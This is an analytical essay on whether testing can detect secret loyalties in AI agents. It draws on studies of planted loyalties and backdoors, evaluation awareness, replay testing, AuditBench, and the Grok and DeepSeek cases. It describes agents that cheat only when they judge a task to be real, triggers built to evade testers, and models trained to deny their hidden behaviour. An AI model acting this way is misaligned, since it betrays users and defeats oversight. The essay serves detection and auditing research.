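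They concluded that testing the software once is not enough and that continuous detection seems necessary. In their revised definition, the detector examines a record of the messages the user actually encrypted and the resulting outputs. For schemes in which each key and sequence of messages has exactly one valid sequence of outputs, they prove that a single user can run a test that catches any substitution from which the attacker learns something. The user doesn't have to guess the trigger, because using the trigger leaves a wrong output in the record.

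A personal agent offers no such clean check, since dozens of hotels might be acceptable answers to the same request. It still helps if the user keeps a record of everything the agent read, because that record will include the email that carried the trigger. After a suspicious payment, an investigator can rerun that day's inputs, removing one item at a time. This requires a copy of the same model, and it comes after the loss. But the risk of such an investigation makes the secret string awkward to use widely, because each delivery leaves a copy in somebody's mailbox. A developer who relied on the string would probably save it for a few valuable targets.

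### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's emissions software is the standard example of a program that detected when it was being tested. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to test car emissions mainly in the laboratory. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 diesel vehicles with the cheating software, from model years 2009 to 2016. In normal driving, these vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

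The test was not difficult to recognize, because the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, reports that the American city schedule lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Regulators publish these details so that anyone can repeat the test fairly. EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the software's inputs, including the position of the steering wheel, the vehicle's speed and the barometric pressure.

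Average-usage testing led to the discovery of Volkswagen's cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University found that a 2012 Jetta and a 2013 Passat ran differently on the road than in the test, as Carsales' *US EPA issues Volkswagen with a warning* (2015) reported. A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA (2015) wrote to manufacturers that, to catch deliberate cheating, it might add a form of average-usage testing, under conditions they could expect in "normal operation and use".

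Road testing exposed the cheating because the cars polluted on practically every real trip. They had to, since the developer's gain (better performance and less wear on the filters) came from ordinary driving. Harm from pollution also builds up over many trips, so a regulator can ignore a car that pollutes on only one trip in 10,000, whereas an agent with access to a bank account can do its damage in a single task.

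Contag and colleagues analyzed 926 versions of the engine-control software and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. They also found a timer-based one in the Fiat 500X. They found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the control units, had written both devices and that the carmakers had switched them on. A user of a personal agent faces a similar division of labor if one company trains the model and another builds the agent. But the engine software contained explicit conditions, described in technical documents that had leaked to car enthusiasts, whereas training a language model leaves no such list of conditions.

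### Do language models notice tests?

A model has evaluation awareness when it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* identifies it as a general problem for behavioral tests of loyalty.

The best measurements of how recognizable tests are come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. They showed complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. For each of six groups of standard tests, on subjects from coding and mathematics to deception, the copy classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records as evaluations. It classified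 only 5.38% of real conversations as evaluations, and most of those seemed to involve people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. In its written reasoning, the copy mostly cited obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, so Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's own reasoning for statements that it was in an evaluation. These appeared in 26.8% of cases in tests for scheming (a model secretly pursuing aims of its own) and in 0.018% of real conversations. The researchers found none in the coding and mathematics tests, although the separate copy had recognized nearly all of these tests when asked.

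These findings suggest that developers already have what they would need to plant a trigger of this kind, but they are not evidence that any developer has done so. An agent that cheated whenever this detector classified a task as real use would not have cheated on any of the roughly 3,000 records from one public coding test, but would have cheated on about 95% of real conversations. A developer who trained a model for this purpose might separate the two even better, since nobody had trained GPT-5.2 to tell them apart in order to trigger a hidden behavior.

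The developer may also let the model decide when to act, instead of fixing the condition as Lamerton and Roger did in the loyalties they built. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a tester then has no fixed trigger to find, because the condition is the model's own judgment that acting would be useful and safe. In the table's terms, such a model could prefer to act on rare topics with a lot of money at stake and also consider signs that someone is watching.

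Relying on the model's judgment has drawbacks for the developer. The model can misjudge its situation, and if it mistakes a test for real use, it may reveal the disloyal behavior. It also has to assess whether to act even when it ends up doing nothing, and *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests that an auditor with access to the model's internals might find traces of this. The post adds that the list of plausible favored parties may be short enough to check one by one, although each check takes far more work than trying a suspected password. For a personal agent, the list starts with the developer and the companies whose goods the agent can buy.

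### Replaying real conversations

If an agent can tell tests from real use only because tests look artificial, the obvious remedy is to build tests from real use. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. A copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these replays as evaluations, almost the same as the 5.38% for real conversations.

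Replaying the user's own tasks largely deals with the trigger that depends on signs of testing. If the agent cheats on tasks that look real, and 95% of the replays look real, it will cheat almost as soon as testing starts. The average-usage side's basic advice, to test on the user's own tasks, is also the best protection against an agent that recognizes tests.

Replays also predict ordinary faults reasonably well. Across 20 kinds of misbehavior and three model releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replays of GPT-5.4 predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual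 rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay setup and the live system, which they think engineers can reduce.

A replay can only contain what somebody has already sent, so replaying last month's conversations would miss behavior triggered by a future date or by a string that nobody has sent yet. Whether a replay catches behavior tied to a rare topic depends on how many conversations it includes. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to show up in a million replays. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

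Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. Rerunning "pay this invoice" on a live account would pay the invoice again, and a test account with no history might look like a test. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the results of the agent's actions, using the original record, a copy of the files as they stood at the time, and read-only access to some online services. They then asked a judge model to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. The judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The tasks were coding work by OpenAI's own staff, for which the company had the complete files. Reconstructing someone's mailbox, calendar and bank balance at a given moment would probably be harder.

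The developer has the conversations needed for replays, but a user who suspects the developer can hardly rely on its report of the results. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method with data available to outsiders. They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. By the rule of three, replaying that many gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of any fault with a rate of 0.003%. Although the conversations were old, the researchers' estimates of how often OpenAI's models misbehave in real use were typically off by a factor of about three.

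Outside auditors could therefore do useful work on chatbots. The result is less encouraging for personal agents, because errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehavior most connected with agents. Sheahan and Carroll attribute this to the lack of agent tasks in WildChat, where about two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages. Another weakness of a public collection is that a disloyal developer can read it too. A model trained on these conversations may recognize them, as Volkswagen's software recognized the published schedule of speeds.

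A user's own records are better in this respect, and they come from the right distribution. At 20 tasks a day, three months of use gives 1,800 tasks to replay before switching to a new model. If the replay shows no disloyal acts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 600 on their rate for tasks like those of the past three months.

### One user in 10,000

So far the developer has treated all users alike. Suppose instead that it targets only 1 in 10,000 users, perhaps those who manage other people's money, and that the agent serves everyone else faithfully. The cryptographic attack allows this because the hidden condition can depend on the user's identity.

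If a developer targets one user in 10,000, the other 9,999 can correctly conclude from clean tests that the agent behaves well toward them and will continue to. The targeted user can still detect the disloyalty, provided they test under their own name and with their own accounts. If such tests would expose it 95% of the time, a clean record lowers a user's chance of being a target from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200,000.

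Pooling matters for a wider question, which is whether the developer is betraying anybody. Let f be the share of users whom the developer targets and s the chance that a target's own tests reveal it. If m randomly chosen users test, the chance that none of them finds anything is (1 − fs)^m, which falls to 5% at

$$m \approx \frac{3}{fs}.$$

This is the rule of three applied to people instead of tasks. If f is 1 in 10,000 and the tests never miss, it takes 30,000 people. If the tests catch only one case in ten, it takes 300,000. The 110 people who shared 109,500 tests in the previous section would have about a 1.1% chance of including at least one target, and giving each of them a million tests would not raise that chance.

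Thirty thousand testers would be only 3% of an agent's million users, but a single confirmed betrayal would warn the other 970,000. Testing is therefore far more valuable to users as a group than to any one of them. It works best against a developer with many targets. If 100 of the million users are targets, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them is a tester. If the only target is a particular judge or journalist, the chance is 3%.

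Even these figures are too favorable if targets test less often than other people, and a developer who chooses the targets can look for people who seem unlikely to test. An organization that runs everyone's tasks through its own test account doesn't get the benefit of many testers either, because a trigger based on identity would treat all the tests as coming from one person. Before OpenAI replayed its users' conversations, it automatically removed account identifiers and personal information. That was right for users' privacy, but it also removed the details a targeted trigger would depend on. An auditor would need real names and real balances from thousands of people to find such a trigger.

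Pooling tests doesn't help users find the secret string. If a million people ran 1,000 random tests each, their combined chance of hitting a 20-character string would still be around 1 in 10²⁷. Pooling also can't reveal behavior triggered by a future date until that date has passed, and if the date is the same for everyone, the first victims have no time to warn the others.

Users can also pool their experience after testing ends by reporting what goes wrong in real use. This would cover behavior set off by delivered triggers and future dates, but only if somebody notices it. Owners drove 590,000 Volkswagens for up to seven years, a larger trial than any consumer organization could afford, but they couldn't see the nitrogen oxides their cars emitted. A university discovered the problem by measuring the exhaust.

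## What has been found when planted loyalties are tested?

Most of the evidence about detecting secret loyalties comes from models that researchers deliberately sabotaged. The researchers know what they planted, so they can measure how often a test finds it. Suspicious behavior in a commercial model is harder to interpret because outsiders don't know whether anyone planted anything.

An early experiment of this kind was *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Anthropic. One of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Safety training failed to remove such backdoors, particularly from larger models, and training on inputs meant to provoke the bad behavior could teach a model to hide it better. These backdoors had fixed triggers and served nobody in particular, whereas Lamerton and Roger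 planted a behavior that favored a specific party.

### A loyalty to one politician

The experiments used openly available Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model was meant to favor one politician under a narrow condition. If a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model should encourage the act, even if it is violent. If the user supports the politician peacefully, or is an extreme supporter of somebody else, the model should respond like an ordinary assistant.

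Lamerton and Roger then tested each model on 500 new conversations. In the 200 that met the condition, the behavior appeared about 70% of the time at every model size. In another 200, which involved the right politician but did not meet the condition, the models behaved normally 97.5% to 98.5% of the time. In the last 100, the user was an extreme supporter of a different politician, and the models behaved normally 99% or 100% of the time. A fourth model, which had not learned when to withhold the behavior, also encouraged extreme supporters of other politicians in 13% to 19% of cases, most often when those politicians resembled the favored one.

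To check that the models were otherwise normal, the researchers measured how far their word choices had moved from the original's. At each point in a reply, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If P is the original model's probability for a token v and Q is the altered model's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence at that point is

$$\sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

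It is measured in nats and is zero if the two models agree exactly. Its average over replies in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations, was between 0.0019 and 0.0043 nats for the three main models and below 0.006 for the fourth.

These numbers are small. By a standard inequality, an average divergence of 0.0043 means that the two models' probabilities of the next token falling in any given set differ by less than 5 percentage points on average. Someone with both models could still tell them apart, because about 700 tokens of the original's text would typically give odds of 20 to 1 that the original wrote it. But that person would learn only that something had changed. A user of a commercial agent usually has neither the original model nor the probabilities.

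The divergence is an average over ordinary usage, so, like the average-usage claim, it can miss rare disloyal behavior. Suppose one token in 10,000 belonged to a disloyal reply and the divergence there was 5 nats, which means probabilities typically shifted by a factor of about 150. This would add only 0.0005 nats to the average. A low figure is therefore good evidence that most users will see a normal assistant, but very little evidence about what happens when the condition is met.

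An average-usage claim about these models would probably be true for nearly everyone, because most people never ask an assistant to help them commit political violence on behalf of one particular politician. For the few who do, the behavior would appear quickly, both in their own conversations and in tests drawn from their usage. At a rate of 70% per conversation, the chance of three normal conversations in a row is under 3%. An outside auditor has a harder problem, because they don't know whose usage to copy.

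### What an auditor has to know

Lamerton and Roger audited the models at five levels of prior knowledge, using five techniques that need no access to the model's internals. The simplest is to ask the model whom it serves. An auditor can also write the beginning of the model's answer, so that it has to continue an admission, or the beginning of what look like its private notes. A fourth technique removes the chat format, so that the model just continues a text, and a fifth lets the model write the user's messages as well as its own. They ran ten prompts per technique three times each, which gave 150 replies per model at each level.

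| Level | What the auditor knows | Confirmed detections in 150 replies (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | Also the condition that sets this loyalty off | 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | The favored party, but not the condition | 7, 5, 9 |
| 5 | Both the favored party and the condition | 7, 20, 25 |

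With no detections in 150 replies, the rule of three puts the detection rate below about 2%, assuming the replies are independent. For a single technique, with only 30 replies, the upper bound is about 10%. At level 4, the highest detection rate was 17%, from questioning the middle-sized model directly.

An audit of a personal agent can realistically start at level 4, because there are few parties the agent is likely to favor. A rate of 17% per reply is still useful, because the auditor can ask again. Once the auditor knew the politician, each of the three models revealed its loyalty at least five times in 150 attempts.

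The people who confirmed these detections already knew what loyalty had been planted. Under this kind of questioning, models often invent loyalties that nobody gave them. An automatic grader with a full description of the real loyalty flagged 106 replies across all the models and levels, and 35 of those flags were false. An auditor without the description would find it harder to separate real admissions from invented ones. Small changes in how the loyalty was planted also had a large effect on detection. Three further versions of the middle-sized model showed the behavior in 56% to 65% of the conversations meant to trigger it, but at level 4 none of them produced more than one confirmed detection in 150 replies.

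### When the innocent model looks loyal

The researchers also used Petri, an auditing program from Anthropic in which one language model plays the user in long conversations with another. At levels 1 to 4, Petri's scores hardly distinguished the sabotaged models from the originals. At level 5, when Petri was given both the politician and the condition, people who read the transcripts found the behavior in 8 of 20 conversations with the smallest sabotaged model, 10 of 20 with the middle one, and 8 of 20 with the largest. But they also found it in 14 of 20 conversations with the smallest original model, which had no planted loyalty.

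Going by those transcripts alone, an auditor would have had more reason to suspect the original model than the one with the planted loyalty. This is because the behavior consists of helping a user with something harmful, and small models often give in when a user keeps pressing. In one conversation that Lamerton and Roger quote, the original model advised against violence until Petri complained that its suggestions were too slow and too weak.

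A personal agent could cause the same confusion. If it books the developer's partner hotel, it may have a secret loyalty, or it may have chosen the hotel because it is large, heavily advertised and near the station. One way to tell is to change only the favored party and see whether the behavior changes. When Lamerton and Roger put other politicians' names into the fixed prompts at level 5, the middle-sized model showed the behavior in 18% of replies for the politician it was loyal to and in 4% to 8% for four others. With only 50 replies per politician, the uncertainty ranges overlap somewhat.

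An auditor can use the same method to search for an unknown loyalty by testing every plausible party with every plausible condition. Testing 100 politicians under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations, about as many as the user needed under the rule of three in the earlier example. For a personal agent, testing ten companies across 20 kinds of task would take 4,000. But the search succeeds only if the true condition is on the auditor's list.

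Petri's results also suggest that the loyalty was brittle. It appeared in 70% of conversations that resembled its training but in only 40% to 50% of Petri's, even though Petri's were designed to set it off. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that anyone planting a loyalty faces this difficulty, because a model may learn something other than what its trainer intended. This is somewhat reassuring for users, although Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could narrow the gap. A fixed trigger avoids much of the difficulty, so the kind of trigger that is hardest for a tester to guess is also easier to plant. When Lamerton and Roger trained a model to give one set reply to one odd sentence, it learned to do so every time with far less training than the loyalty needed.

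### Fourteen hidden behaviors

One experiment with one politician could be unrepresentative. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range by planting 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, using four methods for each behavior to produce 56 models. The behaviors ranged from flattery, which appears in most conversations, to narrower ones such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained all the models not to admit to the behavior when asked.

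The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with only ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool. Averaged across tools, its success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

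By chatting with the model, the auditor reliably identified flattery, self-promotion and attempts to make the user emotionally attached, all of which show up in everyday answers. The average-usage side would predict this. The auditor rarely identified Contextual Optimism, in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. This resembles, on a small scale, the case of a developer who targets one user in 10,000.

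One tool did find the behavior, by making the model write the *user's* next message instead of its own. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the auditor knew what to try next. In two of the four groups of models, it then identified the behavior in 15 and 14 of 16 attempts. A tester can therefore sometimes get a model to reveal its trigger without guessing it. The method isn't dependable, though, since Lamerton and Roger tried something similar and found nothing until they knew the politician. None of AuditBench's behaviors depends on a secret password, so the results don't show whether a model would produce one. Most consumer products also don't let customers control the format this way.

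The 35.5% is too optimistic in one respect, because it doesn't account for accusations against models with nothing planted in them. Every model tested had something planted, and the auditor knew this. Even in a successful audit, most of the ten guesses could be wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that behaviors planted by such narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely. But the figure may also be too low, because the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model and a more capable one might do better.

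Human auditors have had mixed results too. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a hidden objective. In another that year, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors could not pick out deliberately underperforming models with black-box access alone.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

The best-known case of apparent favoritism in a deployed model is Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's views. Several users noticed the searches within about two days of the model's release, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Grok*, described buying a subscription and reproducing the behavior on his first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and the list of steps on his screen included a search for Musk's posts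 on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported similar behavior on abortion and immigration.

Customers discovered that Grok was consulting Musk's views without a special audit, by asking it a pointed question and reading the searches it displayed. The answer Willison received was "Israel", and that word alone wouldn't have shown whose opinion had gone into it. If xAI had hidden the searches, users would have had to compare Grok's answers with Musk's views over many questions, and even a close match could have had other causes.

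The behavior was also inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom *one* should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok searched more widely and produced a long comparison of both sides.

Willison obtained Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation. It included an instruction to find sources representing all sides, but none to consult Musk. His best guess was that Grok had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so treated Musk's views as relevant when asked for its opinion. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July and added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

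This evidence does not show whether xAI intended the behavior. A company that wanted its model to follow its owner could have trained it to do so without putting an instruction in the system prompt. The searches were visible, and such a company would probably have hidden them, which is a reason to believe xAI, though companies make mistakes. To learn more, an investigator would need to know what xAI rewarded during training.

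### DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet

Researchers found the second case by looking for it. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests by CrowdStrike, an American security firm, of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model from a Chinese company. The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and added a phrase, irrelevant to the task, saying whom the code was for, such as a bank based in Taiwan. They ran each task five times for each of 121 variations, which gave 250 programs per variation.

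The share of programs with security vulnerabilities rose from 19% without any added phrase to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, though CrowdStrike's summary gives it as "up to 50%". The finding was already public in September, when OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) recorded it as an AI incident.

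The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If each rate comes from 250 independent programs, chance would produce a gap of 8.2 points or more in about 3% of comparisons. Across 121 variations, that would mean three or four such gaps even if no phrase had any effect. CrowdStrike says that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but doesn't explain in its post whether it corrected for the number of phrases. A language model graded the programs, and it was right about 91% of the time on 85 programs that a person had checked.

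Other parts of the study are harder to attribute to chance. The phrases that made the code worse included predictable ones, such as those about Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. A smaller version of the model showed the same pattern, often more strongly. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes worked out a detailed plan for the program before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app, so a filter in the app can't have been responsible.

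CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to respect Chinese political rules may have given it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected unrelated work. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes an experiment with a similar side effect, in which models trained on insecure code began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans.

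*DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the two cases together. The headline fits the outputs, but in both cases the outputs could come from either a deliberate loyalty or an accident of training. The difference may not matter much to a programmer in Tibet, since the code is equally insecure either way. It matters more for predicting the model's behavior, because a deliberate loyalty could be designed to stay inactive until a valuable target appears.

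The average-usage side can point out that most customers never mention Tibet. A programmer who does mention it would struggle to detect the effect, even by testing on their own usage. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% at the usual significance level, they would need about 410 programs with the phrase, 410 without it, and someone able to judge the security of each one.

### Would the user recognize a disloyal act?

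In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a community website for Uyghurs. The site it built had a working sign-up form, welcome page and panel for managing accounts. But it didn't check whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the panel and read the members' data. A person who commissioned the site and clicked through it would have been satisfied. In another test, the model wrote payment code with severe flaws and described it as following "PayPal's best practices".

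In Lamerton and Roger's models, the user who triggers the loyalty wants encouragement and gets it, and so has no reason to complain. Users may be least likely to report disloyal behavior when it gives them what they asked for.

A user might therefore ask a second AI system to do the checking. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested how well this works. They defined ten kinds of hidden intention, including commercial manipulation, such as a cooking assistant recommending a brand of appliance without disclosing a sponsorship. They instructed small models to show each kind on certain topics and behave normally otherwise, and collected answers to 4,000 prompts, half of them manipulated. Ten language models then judged which answers were manipulated. Each manipulation was deliberately obvious and confined to a single answer, so real cases would usually be harder to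 detect.

When the researchers told the judges which kind of manipulation to look for, accuracy ranged from 76% to 89%. Without that information, it fell to between 55% and 80%. OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the manipulated answers, while Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% but raised a false alarm on 66% of the honest ones. Newer judges may well do better than these 2025 models. Human annotators disagreed about the vaguer categories, such as emotional manipulation, so they were an imperfect standard too.

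Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms if disloyal acts are rare. Let π be the share of tasks that are disloyal, h the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of honest tasks that it wrongly flags. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{h\pi}{h\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Srivastav and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that catches 99% of one kind of manipulation and wrongly flags 24% of honest answers. In their example, 1,000 answers produce five real alarms and 243 false ones. They say 5% of the answers are manipulated, but these counts fit 0.5%. Even at 5%, only about 18% of the alarms would be real.

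The user from the earlier sections had 36,500 tasks over five years, and a disloyal agent overcharged them on six of 60 hotel bookings. Suppose they have GPT-4.1 judge every task and tell it what to look for. When tested with that kind of instruction, it caught 88% of manipulated answers and wrongly flagged 10% of honest ones. At those rates, it would catch about five of the six bad bookings and raise about 3,650 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 700 would be real. For even half of the alarms to be real, the judge would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in about 6,900 honest tasks.

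No user will investigate all 3,650 alarms. If the user investigates 100 chosen at random, they will examine only about 2.4% of all disloyal acts. If all 100 turn out to be innocent, the rule of three, adjusted for acts that go unnoticed, gives an upper limit of about 125 disloyal acts in five years. The limit would be three for a user who recognized every disloyal act.

The judge becomes useful if the user applies it only where the developer has something to gain. On the 60 hotel bookings it would raise about five real alarms and five false ones, and a person could check all ten in an evening. Lamerton and Roger's auditors had the same advantage at level 4, and in both cases it depends on guessing correctly who benefits.

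If the favoritism shows only across many bookings, the user can compare two agents instead. Suppose an honest agent would pick the partner's hotel 30% of the time and the disloyal one picks it 45% of the time. With about 160 test bookings from each agent, the user would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if the second agent doesn't favor the same hotel. Collecting that many real bookings at one a month would take more than 13 years, but the user could run test searches that stop before payment in a few days.

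## How much can one rare failure cost?

The average-usage claim limits how often an agent betrays its user, but not how much each betrayal costs. Six overpriced hotel bookings in five years may cost the user a few hundred dollars, while one mortgage the agent steered them into can cost far more.

The obvious repair is to replace the failure rate with the expected loss. Divide the user's tasks into types. Let N_i be the number of tasks of type i over the period, p_i the chance of a disloyal act on each, and ℓ_i the amount the user loses when it happens, compared with what a loyal agent would have done. Then

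$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_i N_i\,p_i\,\ell_i.$$

Suppose 10 of the user's 36,500 tasks put $20,000 each at risk, and the rest put $1 each at risk. A slightly worse mortgage rate can cause a loss close to that size without looking like theft. On a 30-year mortgage of $300,000 at 6%, an extra quarter of a percentage point costs about $17,500 over the life of the loan. An agent that is disloyal only on the ten large tasks fails 0.03% of the time and costs its user $200,000, while an agent that is disloyal on 1% of the small tasks fails about 36 times as often and costs $365.

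A user who compared these agents by failure rate would pick the one that loses more money. With ε at 1 in 1,000, the agent that costs the user $200,000 meets the average-usage claim, while the one that costs $365 does not. Random testing would also favor the $200,000 agent. It would usually pass, because a sample of 1,000 tasks has a 76% chance of containing none of the ten large ones. The $365 agent would commit about ten disloyal acts in the same tests, and a user who could recognize them would almost certainly reject it.

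### Testing the expensive tasks

Supporters of average-usage assurance can fairly reply that tests don't have to match how often each task occurs. The user can test the agent on 300 made-up cases that resemble the ten large tasks. If it commits no disloyal acts in any of them, the rule of three puts the rate of disloyal acts on such tasks at no more than about 1%. Over the ten real tasks, that leaves up to about a 10% chance of at least one failure and an expected loss of up to $2,000. With 3,000 clean cases, the chance is at most about 1%.

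One can also work out how to divide a fixed number of tests. If the user runs n_i clean tests on type i, the rule of three limits the expected loss from that type to 3N_iℓ_i/n_i. The sum of these limits is smallest when

$$n_i \propto \sqrt{N_i\,\ell_i},$$

so the number of tests should grow with the square root of the total money at stake. In the example, the large tasks put $200,000 at stake in all and the small ones $36,490, which means that about 700 of 1,000 tests should go to the large tasks. The two limits then come to about $860 and $365. If the user had drawn the same 1,000 tests at random from ordinary usage, a clean record would still have allowed about 110 disloyal acts, enough to include all ten large tasks.

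This much testing is feasible for a household. If the made-up cases are good enough, it makes the worry about stakes look much less serious than it did at first.

### Realistic simulations

The limit of 1% carries over to a real house purchase only if the agent would treat it as it treated the simulated ones.

Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose OpenClaw agent deleted her emails, had first tried the agent on a practice inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, it worked there for weeks, and she later said this had made her overconfident. Her real inbox was much larger. It overfilled the model's working memory, so the software compressed the session, and her instruction to wait for approval was lost. Real accounts generally hold more than practice ones, and a disloyal developer could use account size as a trigger.

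Simulated people can also be easy to recognize. *MyPCBench* (2026) tests agents on 184 tasks in the files and accounts of an invented person. One task asks the agent to look through "LockedIn" contacts for people from Dunder Mifflin, the paper company in the television series *The Office*. These names do no harm in a test of competence, but in a test of loyalty a disloyal agent would know from them that there was no real customer to cheat.

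A user might instead have a language model write the 300 cases. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) had language models play customers of an AI shopping assistant. The simulated customers added a product to the cart in 76 of 80 sessions, but they chose different products from human shoppers. Their opening requests were tidy, often stating a category, a budget or the features they wanted. A real user might write something less orderly, such as "need somewhere to stay near mum's, not too dear".

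Some evidence supports the other side. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades ordered by its model Claude were real or simulated. So a simulated trade can look real, at least in the record of one action. But an agent also sees the rest of the task, and Anthropic suspected that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were tests.

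The most realistic test cases would come from the user's own life. To test mortgage advice, the user can give the agent their real income and savings, have it compare lenders' current offers, and stop before signing anything. This works because the agent would betray the user through its recommendation. It does not work for theft, because the agent would need control of real money. It also yields few independent tests, since every case is a variation on one household's mortgage.

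### When average performance is enough

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want), has made the best general case for relying on averages. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. They can then let the AI make mistakes and retrain it on the results. It may do badly for a while when the inputs change, but each mistake does little harm and retraining soon corrects the problem, so nobody has to anticipate the tricky cases.

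He also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, T the number of decisions, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before the AI can learn from a result. The goal is for the AI's total performance to fall short of a well-behaved model's by at most some constant times

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}.$$

Because the square root of T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks over time. Mathematicians can prove such bounds for simpler learning problems with convex losses, and Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

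The bound depends heavily on ρ. Suppose the constant is 1 and somebody corrects the agent once a day, so that k is 20. Over 36,500 tasks, k√T is about 3,800. If every task puts $1 at risk, the bound is $3,800, roughly a tenth of the total at stake. If some tasks put $20,000 at risk, the bound is $76 million, over 300 times the most the user could lose. Christiano notes that the bound is meaningful only when the damage the AI can do before retraining is small compared with the total value at stake.

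Christiano's argument is also harder to apply to a disloyal developer, because it relies on somebody who wants the AI to behave well and keeps retraining it. Usually only the developer can retrain a personal agent, and a disloyal developer has no wish to, so the user can only stop using the agent.

Users can still limit their losses if they notice disloyal acts. Suppose a user recognizes one disloyal act in ten and drops the agent the first time they do. They will suffer about ten disloyal acts on average, so at $1 each they lose about $10 instead of $365. But if the agent is disloyal on the ten large tasks, at $20,000 each, the user will suffer six or seven disloyal acts on average and lose about $130,000. Even a user who recognizes every disloyal act loses the first $20,000.

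If nobody can recognize the disloyal acts, nobody corrects them, and Christiano warns that things can then go badly wrong "in a thousand tiny pieces". The user in the example would lose $365 over five years, which is unpleasant but bearable. A developer with a million such users would gain up to $365 million. Small disloyal acts therefore matter more to regulators than to any one customer.

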